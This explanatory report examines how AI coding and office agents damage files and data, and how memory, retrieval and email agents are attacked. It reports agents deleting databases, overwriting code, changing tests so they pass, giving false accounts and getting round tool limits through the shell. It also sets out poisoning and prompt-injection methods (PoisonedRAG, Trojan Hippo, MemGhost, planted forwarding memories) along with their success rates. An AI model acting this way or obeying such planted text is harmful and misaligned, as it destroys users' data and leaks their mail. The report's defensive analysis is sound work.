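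The evidence for two reports from July 2026 is thinner. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) mentions a Brazilian developer who wrote on X that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted his whole production database. The investor Matt Shumer wrote that the model had deleted nearly all the files on his Mac, and he posted a screenshot of its output acknowledging a serious loss of data. Both men describe their own losses, so there is no particular reason to doubt them, but their posts do not show what the agent had permission to do, which command it ran or how much its user later recovered.

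Gil's main story is an even weaker example of agent damage. On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had wiped the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition. The production company, Mastiff, had supposedly given the agent access to its server. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* brought the claim to a wider audience.

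The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed that the edit was gone, that a backup had failed, and that the premiere would move from 22 November into 2027 while editors recut the season from the surviving raw footage. TV4 first said it was unclear what had happened, then announced that an investigation had blamed the loss on "the human factor" at the production company, and "not AI". Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that finding as a flat denial of any AI involvement.

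On the present evidence, this is a failed backup with a disputed cause, and it doesn't belong in a list of confirmed agent deletions. A broadcaster might prefer to blame a person, and *Aftonbladet*'s sources might be right, but they are anonymous and nobody has published a log from the server. A working backup would have saved the edit regardless of who or what deleted it.

### What 290 public reports contain

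Famous cases are a poor guide to what usually happens, because people pass on the most spectacular. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, took a broader approach. The team, from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, Microsoft Research and Iowa State University, presented its study at SOSP, a leading conference on operating systems. It collected 290 public reports of coding agents that misused the files on a user's machine. ("YOLO mode" is the nickname for letting an agent run without asking permission.)

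The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, ending just before the PocketOS incident. Most (205) are complaints on GitHub's public issue pages, and the rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and the US government's National Vulnerability Database. They cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). The researchers removed duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

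They then sorted the reports by strength of evidence. 158 were incidents with confirmed harm, 49 were exploits that demonstrated a working attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing any effect. To find the causes, the team labelled 100 reports by hand and had an AI agent label all 290. They compared the two sets of labels for those 100, then reviewed the agent's output and refined the definitions.

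Their figures for damage cover the 207 incidents and exploits together. Each percentage leaves out reports in which the answer was unknown.

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Overwrote or altered files 44%, deleted them 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Where was the harm? | Outside the project 42% (system files 15%, personal files 14%, secrets 13%) |
| How did the agent react? | Carried on as if nothing were wrong 68%, apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
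| When did the user notice? | At once 83%, later 10%, not at all 8% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily 31%, with much effort 29%, only in part 17%, not at all 23% |

Overwriting was more common than deletion, although it gets less attention. Agents replaced working source code with empty placeholders, cut files down to zero bytes, or replaced real data with invented data. An overwritten file keeps its name, so the folder listing looks normal. In one report, an agent deleted code that had been causing error messages, and the user missed the deletion because the messages stopped.

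The 42 per cent figure matters because developers tend to think of an agent as working inside one project folder. Programs keep their settings elsewhere on the machine, so an agent often has to leave the folder to do its job. While installing an MCP server, one agent corrupted the settings file and then deleted it, so the user lost every server configuration and token stored there. Another agent tried to repair a missing component and removed all the programs used to build the software.

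In 40 per cent of cases with a known outcome, the user never got everything back. Some had no backup of personal files, and others lost work they had not yet saved to version control, which stores earlier versions of code. PocketOS would probably count among the 29 per cent who recovered with much effort.

Users can't rely on an agent to report the damage it has caused. Only about one agent in five recognised the damage and apologised. One agent announced that no problems had occurred just after it had erased a file. Zhong and colleagues say that in 11 per cent of cases the agent "actively lies", for instance by presenting invented test results as real. "False account" is the safer description, since a public complaint can't establish what a model intended. As in the Replit case, a user has to check the files and the backups directly.

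None of these percentages measures how often agents cause damage. Millions of people use coding agents, and the study doesn't count the sessions in which nothing went wrong. People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a file they restored in a minute, which probably inflates the share of permanent losses. A leak that nobody noticed would produce no report, so the 17 per cent figure may well understate the share of leaks. Demonstrations make up nearly a quarter of the 207 cases, so the table describes what agents can do to files somewhat better than it describes the harm they have done to real people.

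### Why the agents did it

The study sorts the causes in all 290 reports into three groups: the model, the harness (the software around the model) and the user. A report can have several causes. The harness contributed to 218 reports and the model to 168. Users contributed to 105, mostly by letting the agent act without asking (see the section on approval).

The model's most common failure, in 76 reports, was pursuing the wrong goal. An agent asked to archive or rename files deleted them instead. Several agents changed a failing test so that it passed instead of fixing the faulty program. In another 50 reports, the agent understood the task but went beyond its scope. One agent, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all of the project's code. Another needed to find a file in the project but searched the user's entire home directory.

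In 27 reports, the intended action was sensible but the model wrote the command incorrectly. One agent tried to delete a file named with a single tilde (~). In the shell, an unquoted tilde stands for the user's home directory, so the command deleted that directory. Misplaced quotation marks in another command wiped an entire drive. In a Cursor forum thread, *Your AI assistant completely deleted all my files from my computer*, a staff member similarly blamed badly formatted path names in a Windows command that removes folders without asking for confirmation. Programmers have long made the same mistakes, but an agent can issue hundreds of commands in a session, and any of them could contain such an error.

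Prompt injection was a cause in only 21 of the 290 reports, so most of the damage people complain about in public involves no attacker, and a company that defends only against malicious text would not prevent most of it. The low count doesn't make prompt injection a minor danger, because an attacker who steals a password has every reason to keep quiet.

### Why filters miss dangerous commands

Harnesses try to stop harmful commands, and their failures to do so make up the largest group of causes in the study. The simplest safeguard applies to built-in tools. When the model uses the harness's "delete file" tool, the harness can check the file's name and refuse. But nearly every coding agent also has the shell, which can run any program, so an agent barred from reading or deleting a file with the built-in tools can print it with a shell command or delete it with "rm". Agents got round the rules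 in this way in 77 reports. They weren't necessarily trying to evade anything, since a model that gets an error naturally tries another method.

Harness makers added filters that compare each shell command with a list of patterns. At the time of the study, Codex came with 120 such rules and GitHub's Copilot for VS Code with 122, while Cursor had none unless the user wrote some. These filters contributed to 52 reports.

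Their weakness is easiest to see in symbols. Let *c* be the text of a command and *s* the state of the machine when it runs, meaning the files, links and installed programs. The effect on the files depends on both:

effect = *E*(*c*, *s*)

The filter reads only *c*. A ban on "rm" achieves little when "unlink", a search command with a delete option, or one line of Python will also remove the file. The effect of a command can also change. A command to build a project may be harmless until somebody tampers with a component that the project downloads, and then the same command reads the user's private key and alters the machine's settings. A longer list of patterns would catch more commands but cannot catch every harmful one, because no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do before it runs.

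The PocketOS command began with "curl", a standard program that developers routinely use to send web requests. It deleted no local file, and a filter that looked for "rm" would have let it through. Even a perfect guard over the local disk could have intervened only one step earlier, when the agent opened the file containing the token.

A sandbox limits *E* directly by confining commands to certain files, which avoids the problem of reading commands. Problems with sandboxes contributed to 41 reports. Sandboxes blocked legitimate work such as running tests or building a project. Some harnesses then offered to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers led users to switch the sandbox off. Inside the sandbox, the agent could still delete every project file it had permission to change.

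Many of these failures arise because nobody knows in advance which files a task will need, which is also why builders grant broad access. Zhong and colleagues trace 130 reports to fixed policies that were too loose or too strict. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. The researchers' solution is a file system, described in the section on rollback, that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them.

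### Why "never delete" is not a control

One of PocketOS's written rules, which the agent quoted in its message to Crane, forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asked for them. Read literally, the rule did not cover the deletion, because Git is a program that stores versions of code and the agent deleted the volume with a web request. In the same message, written afterward, the agent correctly described the deletion as far worse than anything the rule names.

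A broader rule, such as "never delete production data", might not have prevented the deletion. The agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, though its account may be unreliable. An agent with that belief could make the same call while thinking it was following the rule. A rule in a prompt can't correct a mistake about which disk is which, but Railway's server has the records needed to identify them.

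A rule against deleting anything would have covered the case, but it would also have forbidden a lot of normal work, since programmers remove old files and temporary data all the time. The rule would therefore need exceptions, and if the agent decided what counted as one, the user would again be relying on its judgement.

Models also break clear rules. Zhong and colleagues found 38 reports in which an agent ignored an instruction, sometimes after acknowledging it. In 28 of them, the instruction had dropped out of the agent's context. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the harness replaces older text with a summary, which may omit a rule given at the start. A more obedient model would not help in these cases, because the rule would no longer be in its context.

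Written rules are worth having because, as the experiments on tool choice suggested, they make bad choices rarer. But Crane calls system prompts "advisory, not enforcing". To test whether a safeguard is enforced, one can assume that the model has already produced the worst call it could make, as Muruaga did when he inserted the attacker's call into the run himself. If the only safeguard is a sentence in the prompt, the call goes through, whereas if the agent's token can only manage domains, the server refuses to delete the volume and returns an error.

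## Poisoned knowledge bases, poisoned memory and altered workflows

An agent can also do damage without deleting anything if it writes a false entry that people and programs go on using. The entry may be in a knowledge base (a shared store of documents that agents retrieve passages from), in an agent's memory (notes it saves in one session and reads in later ones), or in the settings of an automated workflow.

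### How a document reaches the model

A language model can't read a 12,000-page wiki each time an employee asks a question. Most companies use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, which finds a few relevant passages and shows the model only those. It works in four steps:

1. Software splits each document into chunks, often a few hundred characters long.
2. An encoder turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an index stores the vectors.
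3. When a question arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector too, and the software scores every chunk by how similar the two vectors are.
4. The software places the *k* highest-scoring chunks in the model's context with the question, and the model writes an answer from them.

For a question *Q* and a chunk *T*, the score is

*S*(*Q*, *T*) = Sim(*f*(*Q*), *g*(*T*))

where *f* and *g* are the two encoders and Sim is a measure of similarity between vectors. The score indicates whether a chunk is about the same subject as the question. Nothing in it depends on whether the chunk is true, who wrote it or when.

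A false entry therefore has to be retrieved by the software and then lead the model to give the wrong answer. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) derived these two conditions in *PoisonedRAG* and based an early attack on them. The conditions can conflict, because a text that only repeats the question scores very high in retrieval but contains no answer, so the researchers wrote each false text in two parts, one to match the question and one to support the wrong answer.

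The researchers added five false texts per target question to a store of 2,681,468 genuine ones, without access to the store, the retriever or the model. The system gave the attacker's answer to 97 per cent of the target questions. Five texts among millions can be enough because only the *k* highest-ranked chunks reach the model. A false text competes with the few passages on its own subject, so the size of the store hardly matters.

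### What later tests found

The 97 per cent figure dates from the era of GPT-4, and later work has qualified it. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) notes that PoisonedRAG works only if false texts outnumber correct ones among the chunks retrieved. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this by adding more correct texts to the store, and the attack's success rate in their set-up fell from 62 to 11 per cent. A newer attack designed to work with a single false text still succeeded half the time.

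*Confundo* (2026) criticises the early tests for using documents too short to need splitting. Splitting a longer document can separate the part that matches the question from the part with the false answer. But the paper's own attack is trained to withstand such conditions, so more realistic tests don't necessarily favour the defender.

Attack success also depends on the model. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) ran 15 attack scenarios on each of five models, and the number that succeeded ranged from 7 (46.7 per cent) on GPT-5.3 to 14 (93.3 per cent) on Llama 4. The sample is small, and both models now have successors.

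Defences need checking for side effects. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, ran the same questions on clean and poisoned stores, with and without each defence. The defences stopped some attacks, but in some cases the defended system gave the attacker's answer where the undefended system had not. A company that looks only at the overall success rate would miss these new errors.

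Redundancy protected the benchmark stores, but a company wiki probably has much less of it. An encyclopedia repeats the same fact on many pages, whereas a supplier's bank details may appear on only one.

### When the agent can edit the store

If an assistant can only read a knowledge base, an outsider who wants to poison it has to get a document into a source that the company indexes. If the assistant can also edit the wiki, one prompt injection sent by email may be enough. The assistant can then overwrite the genuine page, so the correct text is no longer there to be retrieved alongside the false text.

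*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often an agent repeats a false entry that nothing else in the shared memory contradicts. Six agents shared a store for six rounds, and a separate agent then answered a question using only that store. The researchers tested four models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 5. The answering agent repeated the uncontested false entry in 97 to 99 per cent of cases. All the content was fictional, so the models had no knowledge of their own to check it against, as is also true of most facts in a company's wiki.

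*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, a test of 20 models, found that models tend to correct false facts that conflict with what they learned in training. But in a case from *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), an agent correctly calculated a net price of $4,210.78 and then chose $4,738.42, because a stored record of the team's supposedly successful past work supported the higher figure. Without that record, the agent rejected the wrong price as an arithmetic error. The agents ran on a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, and a few such cases can't establish how common the behaviour is.

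If the office assistant uses the page with the supplier's false bank details in 50 answers a day and nobody notices for 14 days, one edit affects 700 answers, compared with 50 if somebody catches it after a day. The employees who received those answers may already have copied the account number into emails, tickets and invoices.

The assistant may also save an answer as a new wiki page, which remains after someone corrects the original. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested a similar situation with an executor, a reviewer and a planner that shared a store containing a revoked policy that searches still returned. The executor acted unsafely on the policy in 354 of 810 runs, and in 352 of those at least one later agent also went wrong. When the researchers stopped the executor from recording its decisions, a later agent still went wrong after 317 of 360 unsafe decisions (88 per cent,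 down from 99). Most of the spread therefore came from the revoked policy itself, and the executor's notes added to it. When software hid revoked records from all three agents, none acted unsafely in 810 runs.

Ordinary use can also contaminate a shared store (Yang, Li and colleagues, *No Attacker Needed*, 2026). A note that is right for one user can produce a wrong result for another.

### Trojan Hippo

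Agent memory has fewer readers than a wiki, but the agent may trust it more. The harness typically puts saved memories in the system prompt, which developers train models to trust more than an incoming email. *AgentCanary* (2026) found that poisoned memory worked against most of the twelve models tested, and many agents seemed to treat retrieved memories as reliable.

*Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack in which an assistant reads a malicious email and saves a note from it. The note has no visible effect until the user mentions a sensitive subject, such as tax or health, in a later session. The assistant then emails the attacker what the user said.

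The researchers built a simulated email assistant that could read, search, send and forward mail, and gave it one of four kinds of memory at a time:

- With an explicit list, the agent saves notes with a tool, and the harness shows it the whole list at every turn.
- With Mem0, a popular memory program, a second model extracts facts from each conversation and stores them for later search.
- With conversation search, the software splits past conversations into chunks and retrieves them by RAG.
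- With full history, past conversations stay in the model's context until the oldest no longer fit.

For each of five sensitive subjects and each kind of memory, an automated search rewrote the attack email until it worked on a practice case. The researchers then tried the best email on four unseen cases, which gives 20 per kind of memory. They assumed an attacker who knew the assistant's system prompt and memory type. After 100 harmless sessions, the attack's success rates were:

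| Memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit list | 85% | 15% |
| Mem0 | 80% | 85% |
| Conversation search | 85% | 80% |
| Full history | 100% | 60% |

The paper's headline range of 85 to 100 per cent uses the best result for each model. The attack succeeded only 15 per cent of the time against GPT-5-mini with an explicit list, so the outcome depends heavily on the combination of model and memory. When the researchers sent the emails written for GPT-5-mini to the larger GPT-5 without changes, the attack succeeded 70 per cent of the time with conversation search and never with Mem0. An attacker who tuned the emails for GPT-5 would probably do better. Newer models have since replaced all three.

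The attack's success rate depended on the order of the harmless sessions and didn't decline steadily as they accumulated. When the researchers shuffled the 100 sessions 20 times for the full-history memory, the attack succeeded every time in 14 of the orderings and much less often in the other six.

They also tested four defences. The table below gives the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro as percentages, with the attack success rate first and the average success rate on seven kinds of ordinary task second. A dash marks a combination the researchers could not apply soundly.

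| Defence | Explicit list | Mem0 | Conversation search | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 / 74 | 80 / 94 | 85 / 99 | 100 / 86 |
| Save only what the user typed | – | 10 / 76 | 5 / 89 | 5 / 75 |
| Save nothing after reading mail | 0 / 54 | 5 / 66 | 5 / 71 | 0 / 57 |
| Cut each entry to 80 characters | 85 / 59 | 20 / 79 | 30 / 89 | – |
| Track outside text and block sending | 0 / 51 | 0 / 65 | 0 / 71 | 0 / 57 |

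Limiting the length of entries did not protect the explicit list, because the search found emails short enough to fit. Only the last defence is backed by a proof. The harness marks a session as tainted once the agent reads the inbox or retrieves a memory saved in a tainted session, and blocks all sending from then on. The planted note can't take effect without tainting the session, so it can't cause a leak.

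That guarantee has a drawback that the average obscures. The assistant can no longer read an email and reply to it without a person stepping in, which is why many users want an assistant in the first place. The defence also leaves the false memory in place, so although the assistant can't mail a user's income to a stranger, it can still give that user wrong advice based on a planted note.

### MemGhost

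*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called MemGhost, in which the attacker could send only one email and got no feedback. The attack succeeded only if the agent saved the false memory, gave no sign of this in its reply to the user, and behaved differently in a later session because of it.

To write that email, the researchers trained a small language model against a simulated agent. They rewarded the model when the agent saved a lasting memory without mentioning that it had done so. Their benchmark, WhisperBench, has 108 cases covering harms such as financial loss and danger to health. They used 52 cases for training and 56 for testing, with a working mail server and invented users.

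The main target was OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs continuously in the background and can check mail on a schedule. With GPT-5.4, the attack passed all three tests in 87.5 per cent of cases when the assistant checked mail by itself, and in 75.0 per cent when the user asked it to. The rates were lower, at 71.4 and 48.2 per cent, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in an agent built with Anthropic's software kit. Five simpler attacks written by hand never succeeded against either model, so a company that tested its assistant with only those could wrongly conclude that the assistant was safe.

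Two design choices affect these rates. The researchers wrote 200 cases and kept the 108 in which the false memory changed OpenClaw's behaviour when placed directly in its files. The results are weak evidence of how often an arbitrary false memory would matter. The malicious email also started in the inbox, so it never had to pass a spam filter.

The defences did poorly. A detector that scanned incoming mail missed 92 per cent of the attack emails. A monitor that reviewed everything the agent did missed 93 per cent of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40 per cent of those on the Claude-based agent. A model trained to ignore instructions in outside text still saved the false memory in 49 per cent of cases.

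Adding one sentence to the user's request, asking the agent to report what it had checked and done, was more effective. It cut the attack's full success rate from 75.0 to 1.8 per cent on OpenClaw and from 48.2 to 23.2 per cent on the agent with Sonnet 4.6. OpenClaw still saved the false memory in 67.9 per cent of cases, but a user who read the report had a chance to notice and delete it. When the assistant checks mail on a schedule, there may be no user to read the report. A notification that the harness sends whenever memory changes would be more reliable, since it doesn't depend on what the model includes in its reply.

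*Hidden in Memory* found similar weaknesses with documents, web pages and code repositories instead of email. Its attacks planted false memories in GPT-5.5 in up to 99.8 per cent of cases. Across the models tested, 60 to 89 per cent of the planted memories led the agent to do what the attacker wanted. All these attacks took place in laboratories, so they show what is possible but not how often it happens.

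### Companies that plant memories in other people's assistants

The best field evidence comes from marketing. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that over 60 days its security researchers had found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies, in more than a dozen industries, to plant favourable memories in AI assistants. All 31 companies were real businesses, and one sold security products.

The companies put the instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button opened the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asked for a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as, for example, a trusted source. Free software for making such buttons was advertised as a way to gain more mentions in AI answers.

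Microsoft found these links in email traffic, so it counted attempts to alter memories, whether or not they succeeded. It noted that the links' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported earlier. Its examples of harm, such as a business ruined by biased investment advice, are hypothetical. The report shows that ordinary companies are willing to try this, but doesn't identify anyone who lost money.

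The buttons would also get past one of the *Trojan Hippo* defences, which saves only what the user typed. That defence blocks instructions in an attacker's email because the email is not part of the user's message. Here the planted instruction arrives as the user's own request, so the defence would save it.

In June 2026, Microsoft described how it protects memory in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant. Classifiers look for injected instructions and remove them before anything is saved. Another check compares explicit memory writes with what the user asked for. The company's audit log records each change to memory, so an investigator can look for changes that nobody requested. Microsoft also advises developers to record a memory's source before saving it, enforce access limits outside the model, and check the memory again when the assistant retrieves it.

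These measures are sensible, but Microsoft doesn't publish how many attacks they catch, and its own testers still succeed against other systems. Its *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* reports that memory poisoning was frequent in a year of authorised attacks on deployed agents, and that one successful injection could carry over into later sessions. The next section covers a 2025 Microsoft test in which a planted memory caused an assistant to forward mail.

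### Altered workflows

An agent with the right access can also change a customer record, a support ticket, a rule that routes requests or a configuration file. The platform then acts on the change whether or not the agent is still running. Suppose one of the office assistant's workflows pays approved invoices every Friday, using the bank details in the wiki. If an administrator shuts down the assistant on Monday, Friday's payment will still go to the wrong account unless someone also corrects the page or pauses the workflow.

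The clearest documented cases involve ServiceNow, a platform large companies use to manage support tickets and internal requests. Its Now Assist agents can find one another and pass on work. In 2025 Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, instructed a harmless-looking agent to pass tasks to more powerful ones. Despite ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection, the agents created, read, changed and deleted records, and emailed the contents of other records to an outside address.

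Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that this was "expected behavior" under certain default settings, not a bug. A company that looked only at the first agent's permissions would have underestimated its blast radius, which included whatever the agents it recruited could do. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* lists the recommended changes: supervising the agents' actions, turning off the setting that lets them override supervision, and monitoring them. AppOmni also advises separating agents with different duties, so that weaker agents can't recruit stronger ones.

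A second AppOmni finding shows how an agent's changes can remain after it has finished. According to CX Today's *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow's API and Agents*, an attacker could impersonate a user and run one of ServiceNow's built-in agents, which at the time could create records in any table. Acting as an administrator, the agent could create a new user, make that user an administrator and reset the password. The new account would still work after the agent's credentials were revoked. The attacker would get in through the impersonation flaw, but the agent's excess access made it easy to create the account.

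Both cases are a researcher's demonstrations, and none of these accounts identifies a customer who was harmed.

A single false entry can also alter several systems. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a help-desk agent investigating why a user named Bob can't log in. The agent finds a support-log entry in which someone at an outside address claims that Bob is a verified administrator. It gives Bob administrator rights and saves a note that he has them, which leads it to trust his requests more in a later session. Withdrawing Bob's rights without correcting the note would leave that extra trust in place.

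Some agents also save "skills", procedures they can reuse in later tasks. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) compared content planted in the current session, in memory and in skills, and found skills the most vulnerable overall. This is likely because a skill is already a set of instructions for the agent to follow.

Agents can also alter the wrong record without an attacker. In a test described in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), a shop's lookup tool matched two customers but showed only one, either hiding the second or including it only in a count. Many agents changed the account they could see, which belonged to the wrong person. Showing every match reduced the errors, but even a partly masked list revealed the other customer's street name. The best version required the user's street and checked it on the server, and agents then completed nearly as many tasks as when only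 one customer matched. Anyone who knows the street can still pass that check, so a real shop would also need a proper login.

A correct rule can do similar damage if the agent forgets when it applies. *MemSecBench* (2026) lists this as a separate kind of memory failure. For example, an agent told to skip a credit check for one trusted customer might start skipping it for everyone.

### Protecting a shared store

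The most direct protection is to separate read access from write access. An assistant that answers questions from the wiki should have a read-only token. Another agent can draft edits, preferably one that never opens mail from outsiders.

*Knowledge Compounding* (2026) describes an agent-maintained wiki that has part of this design. The agent must not change the folder of original documents, and it may write at most eight times per task. But both rules are only in the system prompt, as PocketOS's were. File permissions would enforce the first rule, and a counter in the harness would enforce the second.

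Recording who wrote each entry, and from what source, lets software decide which entries to trust. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a rule that admitted only recent, uncontradicted claims from authoritative sources cut the share of false answers to between 6 and 9 per cent, compared with 22 to 47 per cent under other policies that still answered questions. However, the rule admitted only 13 to 48 per cent of the true claims, depending on the model. It also relied on a label stating the type of source, and false claims labelled "authoritative" could get through, so software outside the agents should assign that label.

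Asking several agents to agree is a poor substitute, because they may all have copied the same entry. With one of the four models, majority voting allowed as much exposure to false beliefs as having no filter. Using a language model as a judge roughly halved the exposure at best and made almost no difference with two of the models.

Authorship records can miss an attack when memory is a graph, in which links between facts help decide what the agent retrieves. An attacker can add links that change which genuine records come up. In *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (2026), such changes misdirected 22 of 499 simulated money transfers (about 4 per cent) that the agent would otherwise have got right. A check on the individual records passed all 22 because the records were authentic. To catch them, a company would have to check the links as well.

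Review before publication gives someone a chance to catch a false entry before anyone reads it. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes keeping new memories from untrusted sources in a separate area until the software that runs the agent promotes them. The software promotes only structured entries with little authority, which limits what the agent can remember. On a wiki, the assistant could submit its edits as drafts. If 200 of the 12,000 pages contain bank details, access rights or instructions that workflows follow, a person could review changes to those pages and leave the rest to automatic checks. Reviewers also make mistakes, which the section on approval discusses.

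For memory, the simplest boundary is between users. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests with invented users in which one person's entries leaked to another because the agent searched a common pool. Giving each user a separate store blocked the leak, as did filtering entries by owner or checking the owner before the model saw the text. The same boundary would keep a planted memory out of other people's sessions. A company wiki can't work this way because it is meant to be shared, but an agent's notes can stay private by default and enter the wiki only after review. Keeping them private also makes a poisoned store easier to clean, as the section on rollback discusses.

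## Silent forwarding of sensitive mail

A mailbox is unusually dangerous to put under an agent's control because strangers can write to it, it holds secrets, and the agent can send those secrets to anyone. Few wikis or databases have all three properties.

Anyone who knows an email address can send text to the agent that reads its mail. *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (Considus, 2026), written by the developer of a program that connects assistants to Proton mailboxes, compares the inbox to a dialogue box that strangers can type into. Criminals have started to exploit this. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails aimed at both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. The finding doesn't establish that any assistant obeyed them.

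Most online services let users reset a forgotten password through an emailed link, so anyone who can read a mailbox can often take over the accounts registered to it. A mail agent can therefore reach accounts on services for which it has no token.

An agent that can send mail also sends it from the employee's real address, which colleagues and customers trust. By September 2026, inbox management had become an ordinary consumer feature. In *Claude can help manage your email inbox, but there are some risks*, Egbon (2026) warned readers against letting Claude send messages without their approval.

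### Three conditions for a leak

The best-known account of how an attacker gets data out of an agent comes from the programmer Simon Willison, who also coined the term "prompt injection". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
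- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data out

The last condition covers much more than sending mail. If a tool can load a web page or an image, the address it requests can contain the stolen data. A link shown to the user can also leak data if the user clicks it. Removing an agent's "send" tool may therefore leave other ways for data to leak.

Willison was mainly concerned about people combining tools from different makers, which MCP makes easy. One tool reads private files, another reads public web pages, a third makes web requests, and no single vendor is responsible for the combination. A single mailbox connector is enough to create the same risk, because the inbox contains both private data and untrusted content, and the send function can send the data out.

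He advises users to avoid the combination and distrusts products that promise to detect 95 per cent of attacks. With email, even a 5 per cent failure rate matters because an attacker can easily keep trying. If a filter stopped 95 per cent of malicious emails and each attempt were independent, 50 differently worded emails would have a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that catches one wording will probably catch similar ones, but the attacker can vary the wording.

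Willison's conditions describe theft by prompt injection. A compromised component can leak mail without any untrusted text because its code already contains the attacker's instructions, and an agent can also start copying mail by mistake. Keeping strangers' messages away from an agent removes the most common opening for an attacker, but mail can still leak.

### Old mail and new mail

An attacker can take the mail already in the archive, or arrange to receive each new message as it arrives. Let *A* be the number of archived messages the agent can reach, *v* the number of new messages per day, and *t* the number of days until someone stops the leak. The most that an attacker can get is then

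archive leak = *A*

standing leak = *v* × *t*

If the invented office assistant's mailbox has received 80 messages a day for three years, *A* is 87,600, compared with 2,400 messages in the earlier example of a 30-day leak. Leaking the archive is probably far worse for trade secrets or medical details, but new mail is more useful for getting into other accounts. Password-reset links and login codes in old messages have mostly expired, while an attacker who receives new mail can request a reset and use the link as soon as it arrives.

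The two kinds of leak also call for different responses. An archive leak may be over by the time anyone finds it, but a standing leak continues until someone removes whatever sustains it, which could be a forwarding rule in the mailbox, a note in the agent's memory or altered code. Shutting down the agent stops a leak that depends on its memory, but not one that depends on a forwarding rule, because the mail server carries out the rule by itself.

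### A planted memory that forwards mail

In 2025 Microsoft published a list of the ways agents fail, along with a test of one of them by its red team, the staff who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, the accompanying whitepaper by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, gives the full description.

The team built an email assistant on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model long since superseded. The assistant could reply to an email, ignore it or notify the user. It could also search its memory and decide for itself what to save there.

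The first email the assistant received was malicious and led it to save an instruction in its memory to forward mail about the company's code and APIs to an outside address. The team then sent 30 harmless emails. Ten of them called for a reply, and all ten concerned code and APIs. The assistant forwarded four of these to the outside address. It replied to the other six without checking its memory, so the planted instruction had no effect on them.

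The researchers then edited the system prompt to encourage the assistant to search its memory before answering any email, and the success rate rose above 80 per cent.

With only ten emails, a result of four out of ten is compatible with an underlying rate of about 17 to 69 per cent. The increase is better evidence than either figure, because the team had already seen why the first version failed and changed the relevant behaviour. But the new prompt singled out code infrastructure as a subject on which to consult memory, and the attacker had chosen the same subject. The effect might be smaller for mail about other subjects, such as salaries.

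Users want an assistant that remembers what they have told it, so a well-meaning developer who sees it forget will probably add a line like this one. In this design, the same line also makes a planted instruction work more reliably. The *Trojan Hippo* experiments with Gemini 3.1 Pro found that newer models don't remove the problem.

In the whitepaper, the assistant still handled unrelated emails correctly after the poisoning, so a user who checked a few replies at random would probably have found nothing wrong. When the planted instruction simply asked for forwarding, the assistant often mentioned the forwarding in its reply to the sender. After the researchers reworded the instruction, the assistant answered the sender normally and forwarded the thread in a separate step.

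Bryan and colleagues recommend checking memories when the assistant saves and retrieves them. Microsoft repeated much the same advice in 2026 and added that developers can restrict which components may use the memory and what format an entry may have. The test was a demonstration using invented mail on a purpose-built system, so nobody lost anything.

### One added line in postmark-mcp

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, maintains an MCP server for it on GitHub. In September 2025 the security firm Koi reported that a developer had copied that server's code and published it as "postmark-mcp" on npm, a public registry that programmers install packages from. Koi called the package the first malicious MCP server found in the real world.

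Versions up to 1.0.15 worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16 added a single line of code that put an address belonging to the developer in the blind-copy field of every outgoing message, where the other recipients couldn't see it.

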